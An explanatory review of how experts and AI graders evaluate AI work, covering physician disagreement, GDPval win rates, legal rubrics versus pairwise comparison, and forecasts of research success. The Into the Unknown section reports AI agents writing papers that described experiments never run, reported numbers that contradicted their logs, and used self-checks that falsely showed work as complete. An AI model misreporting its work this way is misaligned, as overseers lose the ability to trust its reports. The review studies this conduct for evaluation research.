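OpenAI had physicians grade replies on 34 "consensus" criteria, each approved by at least two physicians and applicable to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The grades came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each being one reply judged on one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and graders disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

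In its summary, OpenAI puts agreement between physicians at about 55% to 75%, lower than the 77.5% implied by the figures above. The two probably measure different things, since OpenAI's range nearly matches the macro-F1 between physicians, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's seven themes.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36. The physicians clearly agreed more often than they would by chance, but a single physician's verdict is an unreliable reference for any one case.

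Doctors also disagree about diagnoses that don't involve AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for a borderline category. In field trials of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for major depression.

Agreement can be much higher on a different task. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians graded replies about 53 diseases and conditions. The researchers compared each physician's grades with those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. Kappa averaged 0.81 but was only 0.48 to 0.69 for criteria about applying evidence.

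### Where the disagreement comes from

Perhaps some physicians are simply stricter than others. To test this, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of the grades into three parts:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

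The first part reflects how much physicians differ in general strictness. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average marks a criterion as "met" about 7 percentage points less often. The second part reflects how much harder some criteria are to meet than others, and its standard deviation is about 17 percentage points.

The table divides up the variation in the grades, so the 81.8% in the last row is not a share of the disagreement between physicians. Even if physicians agreed on every case, some replies would meet a criterion and others wouldn't, and that variation would appear in the last row.

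If two graders differ in 22.5% of cases, the variance between grades of the same case averages half of that, or about 0.11. This disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Differences in how strict physicians are in general explain only about 4% of the disagreement variance (0.0043 / 0.11), so replacing the strictest physicians would barely reduce it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

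The wording of the criteria doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Which criterion the physicians were grading accounted for 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. But the analysis covered only criteria that several physicians had already approved. It left out the thousands written for single conversations, which might cause more disagreement.

Most of the disagreement seems to depend on the particular combination of physician, reply and criterion. Suppose the criterion is "asks about other medicines", and the reply ends with "tell his doctor about anything else he takes". One physician might accept that and another might not, even though neither is stricter in general. A statistical model that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance at predicting which cases the physicians would disagree on.

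### Middling replies and missing context

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagree most about replies of middling quality. Disagreement was 1.9% where more than 94% of votes were "met" and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because they measured quality with the same votes, and a reply whose votes are all "met" can't have any disagreement. When they left a case's own votes out of the quality measure, the pattern remained, but quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The evidence that physicians agree about clearly bad replies is weak, because the lowest group included every reply with less than 50% "met" votes.

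In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about replies from the same 11 models. Agreement was often poor on replies that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was below 0.6 in 28.6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 5.3% to 6.5% for the three models with the highest agreement.

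Missing information had a larger measured effect than anything else about the conversation. Physicians had separately labelled HealthBench conversations according to the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Borgohain and Mariathas report these differences as odds ratios. The odds of disagreement are the number of cases with disagreement divided by the number without it. They are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 when nothing is uncertain, so the odds ratio is about 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). The rate of disagreement slightly more than doubles, from 13.2% to 28%.

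For true medical uncertainty the odds ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. This doesn't mean that doctors agree about hard medical questions, because two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply met the criterion "says that the evidence is mixed".

In the dizziness example, the daughter never names the drug. Some physicians might want the model to ask before giving any advice, while others might accept general advice with a warning. Adding the drug and dose to her message could remove that disagreement, but the study didn't test this by adding information to the same conversations and having physicians grade them again. Conversations with missing context may also have had harder criteria, such as whether the model asked the right question. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation, so adding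 the missing context would probably leave most of the disagreement.

### Error or legitimate difference

When two physicians disagree, one of them may have made a mistake. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat variable professional judgement roughly this way in their book *Noise*. On that view, the remedy is to average over more graders. If all the disagreement in HealthBench came from independent mistakes that were equally likely in every case, a 22.5% disagreement rate would mean each physician was right about 87% of the time. A majority of three physicians would then be right 95% of the time, and a majority of five 98%.

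Two competent physicians may also disagree because they have different standards. OpenAI lists differences in risk tolerance, specialisation and communication style among the causes of disagreement, alongside ambiguous criteria. Suppose 60% of all physicians would accept a warning as clear enough and 40% wouldn't. A majority of a random panel of five would accept it 68% of the time, so another panel could easily reverse the verdict. A majority of a panel of 101 would accept it about 98% of the time. The larger panel reliably shows what most physicians think, but the label "met" doesn't show that 40% of all physicians disagree.

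These two views lead to different ways of combining grades. If disagreement is error, a developer should take the majority verdict, perhaps after letting the graders discuss the case to catch each other's oversights. If disagreement is legitimate, the developer should keep the split, and could give a reply 60% of the points when 60% of physicians approve of it. Readers could then tell a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. Minority opinions may matter most when advice is dangerous, because a majority vote would discard a warning from two of ten physicians that a reply could kill someone.

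HealthBench's data can't show how much of the disagreement between physicians comes from error and how much from differing standards. When two graders split, there is no majority, and no physician graded the same case twice. A repeat test would help, because a physician who reverses her own verdict a month later probably didn't hold a firm standard. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade chatbots, a good part of their disagreement is error.

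Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to store every physician's grade, because the individual grades can't be recovered from the majority. The choice matters less for a model's average score than for the verdict on one reply, because random errors mostly cancel over thousands of cases. They cancel less well if, as the ClinConsensus results suggest, some models write more of the borderline replies that physicians disagree on.

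### Narrower questions

Developers can also try to prevent disagreement by asking graders easier questions. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how a team at Google replaced rating scales with precise yes-or-no questions. A grader might answer whether a reply mentioned the patient's blood sugar and whether it mentioned her weight, instead of rating from 1 to 5 how well it used her data.

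Agreement between graders rose significantly. The team measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is higher when more of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than between the graders. Splitting up broad questions produced far too many for people to answer, so the team had Google's Gemini model select the questions relevant to each reply. Gemini's selections were only 77% accurate when judged against the majority view of three medical experts, but the gain in agreement remained. Grading with the shorter lists took less than half as long as with the full set, and less time than with the rating scales.

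Graders can agree without measuring quality, so the team also checked whether the scores tracked it. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity, a model answered health questions once with the person's full data and once without key measurements. Automated yes-or-no grading consistently gave lower scores to the replies written without those measurements, while the rating scales often missed the difference. This is encouraging, but the test favors the yes-or-no method, because replies written without particular data will naturally score lower on questions about whether they used it. The same questions might miss poor reasoning about data the model did have. The study covered only metabolic health.

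HealthBench already uses yes-or-no criteria, and its physicians still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. A yes-or-no criterion can still be vague. Graders rely on their own taste as much when deciding whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" as when scoring it on a five-point scale. They rely on it much less when the criterion is specific, such as "states that the drug can cause fainting."

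Precise criteria can lose information, and Metwally and McDuff acknowledge that the finer judgements a rating scale allows are sometimes useful. Under the fainting criterion, a prominent warning and a passing mention in the last line both count as "met". A reply could also meet twenty such criteria and still be a confusing list that would frighten the patient.

Another option is to grade against published treatment guidelines instead of individual opinion. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) grades both models and physicians this way, on a four-point scale. Guidelines give graders a common standard, but they can be out of date, differ between countries or fit a particular patient badly. The study has separate tests for the first two problems. Its physician raters saw the reference answer and the automated grader's first rating before confirming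 or correcting that rating, which probably drew them towards it.

Grading only narrow items may leave out the qualities that patients notice. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with two AI systems in simulated consultations. The researchers ran ten scenarios twice, with different actors as the patient, to see whether the ranking of physicians and AI systems stayed the same. On narrow items written for each case, the two rankings were fairly similar, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.92. Broad ratings of how clearly the doctor explained things and how well they addressed the patient's concerns had poor reliability, so a developer who kept only the reliable items would no longer measure those two qualities.

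## Professional and research work graded by experts

Panels that grade professional and research work often make pairwise comparisons, without being told who or what produced each piece. This is because an expert who struggles to mark a report out of five may still find it easy to say which of two reports she would rather use. Other panels use a rubric written in advance.

### AI work compared with a professional's

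*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether AI systems can do the work of experienced professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work in fields such as law, nursing and industrial engineering. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

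OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. For each one, people who work in that occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled deliverables from AI systems and a professional. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated the best model's work (Claude Opus 4.1) as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, several models scored above 50%, and the best scored about 74%. These figures count ties as successes, so the share of outright wins is lower. Epoch AI shows the two measures separately.

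Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of GDPval and reports scores in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra should win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. An Elo gap between two models doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

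GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. This figure includes agreement by chance. If two graders picked at random but favoured the professional 60% of the time, they would agree in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). The correction used in Cohen's kappa would then give (0.71 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.40, close to the 0.36 for HealthBench's physicians.

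Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. We should therefore expect more disagreement as models' work gets closer to that of professionals.

Much of this disagreement averages out in the overall win rate. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. If all nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way, the margin would be nearly 7 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, which is small enough to show the progress since 2025. Results for a single occupation are much less reliable because they depend on only five tasks.

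### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. To find out, OpenAI had other experts look at the deliverables from GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's:

| Second expert's view of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but the professional's was better | about 48% |
| Not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |
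| Better than the professional's | about 23% |

GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so roughly 2% of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic. A model with the same win rate could have five times as many catastrophic failures. The experts didn't rate the professionals' work on this scale, so we can't tell whether 2% is high for the occupations in the test.

A single preference also combines qualities that buyers might weigh differently. Layout is part of the job for a consultant preparing a client's slides, but a hospital choosing a drug would care much more about accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 won more comparisons than GPT-5 and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI removed them with a longer prompt telling the model to check its files. This prompt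 and changes to the software around the model together raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 points.

The comparisons may not have been fully blind, either. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI work could have rated it higher or lower for that reason, and the study can't show whether they did.

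Finally, GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A high win rate is therefore evidence of how well a model does work that someone has already defined carefully, and defining the work may be much of a professional's skill.

### Making an open research problem gradable

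GDPval's method needs a finished human deliverable for comparison, which doesn't exist for a research question that nobody has answered. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists to define a good answer in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that each would have to meet.

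One of the original papers is about choosing where to take measurements when each one is expensive. If the task were only to write a good follow-up, a grader would have to judge the value of whatever idea the AI system came up with. The scientist's direction narrows the task to finding a strategy that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing methods.

Graders could still disagree about how much faster the new method must be. An early draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. For the strongest grade, the final version requires a substantial speedup on at least four of the five, meaning that the new method matches the older methods' final accuracy with at most half as many measurements. A grader can check this without deciding whether the paper is good science.

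About half of the directions have no single number to improve. One is the question of how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so the system has to work out which experiment would answer it. The scientists could still specify what evidence they would need.

The conditions are split into two rubrics. One covers the particular research direction, including the files to submit and the results to reach. The other covers integrity, for example whether the paper's numbers can be traced to the experiment logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted both rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

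Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition they would have to meet. They had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times. GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, graded the 135 resulting papers. It checked each paper, its code and its logs four times, and a condition counted as met if at least three of the four checks found that it was met.

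None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Integrity conditions met | Conditions for the research direction met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Six others | 0 of 90 | 54% to 67% | 44% to 71% |

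The zero partly reflects how strict the test is. If a rubric had 20 conditions and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. Some failures also involved record-keeping, as 128 submissions lacked adequate required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientists' success conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of its 15 papers.

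Strict grading doesn't explain the integrity failures. Even with a threshold of 90%, six of the nine agents had no passing paper. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had never done.

Not all of this looks like deliberate deception. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but based it on the faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs finished. Someone who read only the paper could easily have missed this. Lee and colleagues could find it because agents had to submit their code and logs, which a panel comparing two finished papers wouldn't normally see.

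GPT-6 Astra's first place is less certain than the overall result, because it also did the grading and models often favour their own work.

### What the scientists' rubrics missed

Lee and colleagues also tested whether conditions written in advance match what scientists think after reading a paper. They gave each original author three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and asked three questions. Then they split the answers into separate remarks, checked whether the rubric addressed each one, and checked whether the automated grader had reached the same verdict:

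| Question to the scientist | Remarks | Addressed by the rubric | Same verdict, where addressed | Addressed with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For scientific quality and impact, the rubric and its grader reproduced only about half of what the scientists said. The exact figure is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 75% runs from 52% to 100%, but we would expect the decline because a paper can meet every requirement the scientists wrote down and still be uninteresting.

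Some of the missing remarks would be hard to turn into conditions. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated its own method. Two rubric items covered this topic, but a grader can easily give a section credit for being there without noticing that its argument is missing. Here the grader marked both items as substantive because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones by name. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there, but they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

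The check started from the scientists' remarks, so it can't measure how many of the grader's other complaints the scientists would have accepted. The perfect score on the first question is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every paper fell short and a grader that failed everything would have agreed with most of the scientists' complaints.

Experts can avoid the limits of a fixed list by grading without one. Lee and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Kirgis, Kapoor and others in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers graded AI agents' attempts after the agents had finished. These graders could object to anything they noticed. However, this method requires experts to read every new attempt, and their standards may shift as they read.

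### Lawyers who used both formats

Comparing rubric scores with pairwise preferences directly requires similar experts to grade the same tasks both ways. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to do this for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. Each lawyer used both formats during the study, but only one on any given task.

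There was no answer key, so the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. They then tested which format recovered that order.

Pairwise comparison did far better than rubric scoring on the main measure, the rank correlation between the lawyers' pooled verdicts on each task and the intended order. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and random ordering would average 0. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons also took less than half the time.

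The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual verdicts. The lawyers preferred the intended better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling verdicts makes a modest advantage look large. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task, and if each had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. A firm that asks one lawyer to compare two drafts should expect a much less reliable verdict.

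The rubrics did badly partly because they often failed to separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. A sharp analysis and a dull one get the same point on a criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause". Adding graders can't fix this if no criterion covers the difference.

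But the lawyers may have been rewarding length, because the better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, then brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 repeat comparisons. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these, down from 70.3%.

Suppose that being longer adds L points to the excellent answer's win rate, that being shorter takes L points away, and that its other qualities add Q points in both cases. Then:

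- 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time (95% interval roughly 51% to 63%). That isn't clearly better than the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The calculation could also overstate the length bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

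Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal writing, raises two further objections. The first is that the prompts raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. The second is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues did test answers with mixed strengths and found a similar gap between the formats, but only with language models as graders.

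JudgmentBench is good evidence that the rubrics it tested missed differences that lawyers could see. It is weaker evidence that pairwise comparison measures legal quality, because much of that method's advantage over the rubrics disappeared when the longer answer was worse.

### Pairwise rankings where the right answer is known

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used questions with known answers so that they didn't have to define quality. They had models write free-text answers to five standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. A language model then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one. The study therefore tests the pairwise format but not the human experts who usually apply it.

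To turn the comparisons into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

If two models' strengths differ by 1, the stronger one should win 73% of the time. The fitted strengths are the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

On four of the five benchmarks, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The fifth, SimpleQA, tests factual knowledge, and the main judge could answer only 4.9% of its questions. The judge's comparisons still put 44 of the 55 model pairs in the right order. When the same judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect, it got only 34 pairs right. Stronger judges performed about equally well with both methods.

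The result is surprising because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge must have used something other than correctness to choose between them. One clue was that some models kept going after their final answer, repeating the question or their last sentence. In an experiment with 500 pairs, adding repetition to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no clear effect when one answer was right and the other wrong.

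Judging by appearance worked here because models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. A developer could train away the repetition without improving accuracy, and judges who relied on that clue would then be misled. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons. They also leave open whether their result applies to work with no correct answer, where a judge has no error to notice and style may matter more, as it seems to have for the lawyers.

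Like a win rate, even a perfect ranking is only relative, so it can't show whether the best model is good enough.

### Serious errors and unexpected answers

Nagl considers rubrics the better default when someone needs both a grade and the reasons for it. A preference gives an author no explanation, and a rank changes when the other candidates change. Rubrics can also help graders agree. In a German law exam marked on an 18-point scale, graders' marks for the same script were spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one, though a different group graded each way.

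Legal Research Bench, which Nagl reviews, applies this approach to research answers. Lawyers wrote yes-or-no criteria for 413 questions about US law, and language models normally do the grading. To test that grading, three lawyers judged answers on a sample of 341 criteria. Agreement among the lawyers, corrected for chance, was 0.64, well above the agreement among HealthBench's physicians. This may be because each legal criterion was written for a single question, but differences between the two fields could also explain it.

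As in HealthBench, points for good content can outweigh a dangerous mistake. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a language model graded three AI-written legal judgments using an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them 8 to 37. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, which the model evidently didn't treat as disqualifying.

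Nagl recommends deciding in advance which errors should fail a piece of work, but the Polish study didn't test whether that would have helped. The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* works this way, failing a paper for a single invented result. But when the same rule applies to every condition, it also fails an excellent paper for a missing file.

A rubric can also penalise a good answer that its author didn't foresee. German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer. Into the Unknown gives AI agents no such protection. Suppose an agent discovered early on that a scientist's proposed direction couldn't work and wrote an important paper on a related question instead. The agent would fail because the conditions apply to the original direction, though experts free to compare papers as they liked might well choose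 the agent's. Lee and colleagues accept that narrowing or changing a project can be reasonable in research, but they wanted to know whether an agent could carry out the project it was given.

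## Do expert judgements predict later results?

Experts who grade a research proposal are partly predicting how it will turn out, so carrying out the proposal tests their judgement. Researchers can also ask people to predict which published findings will replicate, then repeat the work to check. In the studies so far, experts have shown little ability to pick research ideas that work and a moderate ability to pick findings that replicate.

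### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started from ideas that experts had scored in an earlier study. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways to prompt language models. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

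For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose topics they knew, such as safety or factual accuracy, and the organisers then randomly gave 19 of them a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. All scores are out of 10:

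| | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher on all four measures beforehand but lower on all four afterwards. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 means a major AI conference should reject the paper.

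Poor execution probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' decline, because reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. The researchers with AI ideas did spend less time on them, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the other group, which may have contributed a little.

### Why the drop is significant and the final gap is not

After execution, the human ideas scored 0.66 points higher than the AI ideas on effectiveness, but this difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27). The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003).

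In the study by Si and colleagues, scores given beforehand were only weakly related to scores given afterwards. On effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. Si and colleagues say that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas, but subtracting one score from the other adds noise when the two are so weakly related.

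A better explanation is that the difference in drops is a much larger number, because it combines two gaps:

difference in drops = AI lead before + human lead after = 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83

The combined figure is 2.8 times as large as the final gap but about 1.4 times as noisy, if the two sets of scores are equally noisy and unrelated. Most of that figure comes from the AI ideas' initial lead. The study is therefore good evidence that the original reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

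The human lead becomes significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately. But each project had four or five reviews, and a failed experiment would get low marks in all of them, so treating the reviews as independent counts one failure several times. The tests on individual reviews were also one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

When a panel is used to choose between ideas, the low correlations matter more than the averages. With a correlation of 0.17, an AI idea that scored one standard deviation above average beforehand would be expected to score only 0.17 standard deviations above average later. On excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32. These estimates are rough because there were only 24 ideas, and the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers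 could see experimental results.

### What reviewers assume about untested ideas

The reviewers' comments suggest why their scores changed. Before execution, they often assumed the experiments would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After execution, almost all of them considered the results. They also pointed out missing comparisons with other methods and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

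Reviewers who assume that every idea will work tend to favour ambitious ideas that probably won't. Suppose a paper on one idea would deserve an 8 if the method worked and a 2 if it didn't, and the method has a 10% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. A more modest idea that would deserve a 6 if it worked and a 2 if it didn't, with a 60% chance of working, has an expected score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. A reviewer who imagines both ideas succeeding will prefer the first, even though its expected score is lower.

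Some AI proposals also included plans that were unlikely to be carried out. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher on that project used a language-model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped the planned human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but from none of the human ideas. Without those six, effectiveness scores still fell 1.87 points more for AI ideas than for human ideas, so the cuts explain little of the difference.

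Experts also struggle when they only have to say which of two ideas works better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed NLP researchers 45 pairs of ideas from conference papers, with the results removed. Five people judged each pair, and their majority picked the better-performing idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill, but probably not much. Mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled the experts.

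The experts' level of agreement gave little indication of this. On average, an expert voted with the majority 75.1% of the time, about as often as conference reviewers do. If five people voted by tossing coins, each would be in the majority 69% of the time.

The descriptions did contain useful information. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, so it wasn't just favouring the latest method. On the 45 pairs the experts judged, it scored 64.4%. That was seven more correct answers than the experts gave, too small a difference to settle which was better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a much smaller model after similar training.

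The researchers also had their system predict whether each of 33 ideas from the execution study would beat its baseline. It was correct for 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system works on unpublished ideas.

### Studies with stronger models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores of its ideas are weak evidence about what current models would propose. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and evaluated their ideas with experiments instead of reviewers. The models proposed ways to improve two training procedures, software tested the proposals automatically, and the models used the results to propose more.

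Within ten rounds, this search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other task, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The method needs a cheap experiment with a numerical result, which a hospital choosing a drug doesn't have.

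*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, can predict the results of experiments they design. Six models read recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result, gave a probability of passing it and ranked the experiment against the other four. Other AI agents then attempted all 415. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a baseline that used the pass rate on the other papers as its forecast.

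The models were less successful at choosing which experiment to run. Their first choice was the one that the study's auditors later valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the model had written first worked about as well, with a measured advantage for the model's own choice of only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The auditors were all language models and no people made the same forecasts, so we can't tell from this study how the models compare with experts.

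*TasteVal* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a baseline set by 24 researchers on eight AI research tasks, and the model did better at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. But the test supplies the research problem, and a model that can run experiments doesn't have to judge an idea from its description alone. None of these studies compares human and AI ideas before and after the ideas are carried out, so we don't know whether reviewers would still overrate ideas from current models.

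### Predicting which findings will replicate

Experts have more information when they judge a published finding than when they judge a proposal, because they can see the result, the sample size and the p-value. SCORE, the programme in which about half of the tested papers replicated, also collected predictions of the outcomes in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a study replicated. In repliCATS, groups judged a claim, discussed it and judged it again.

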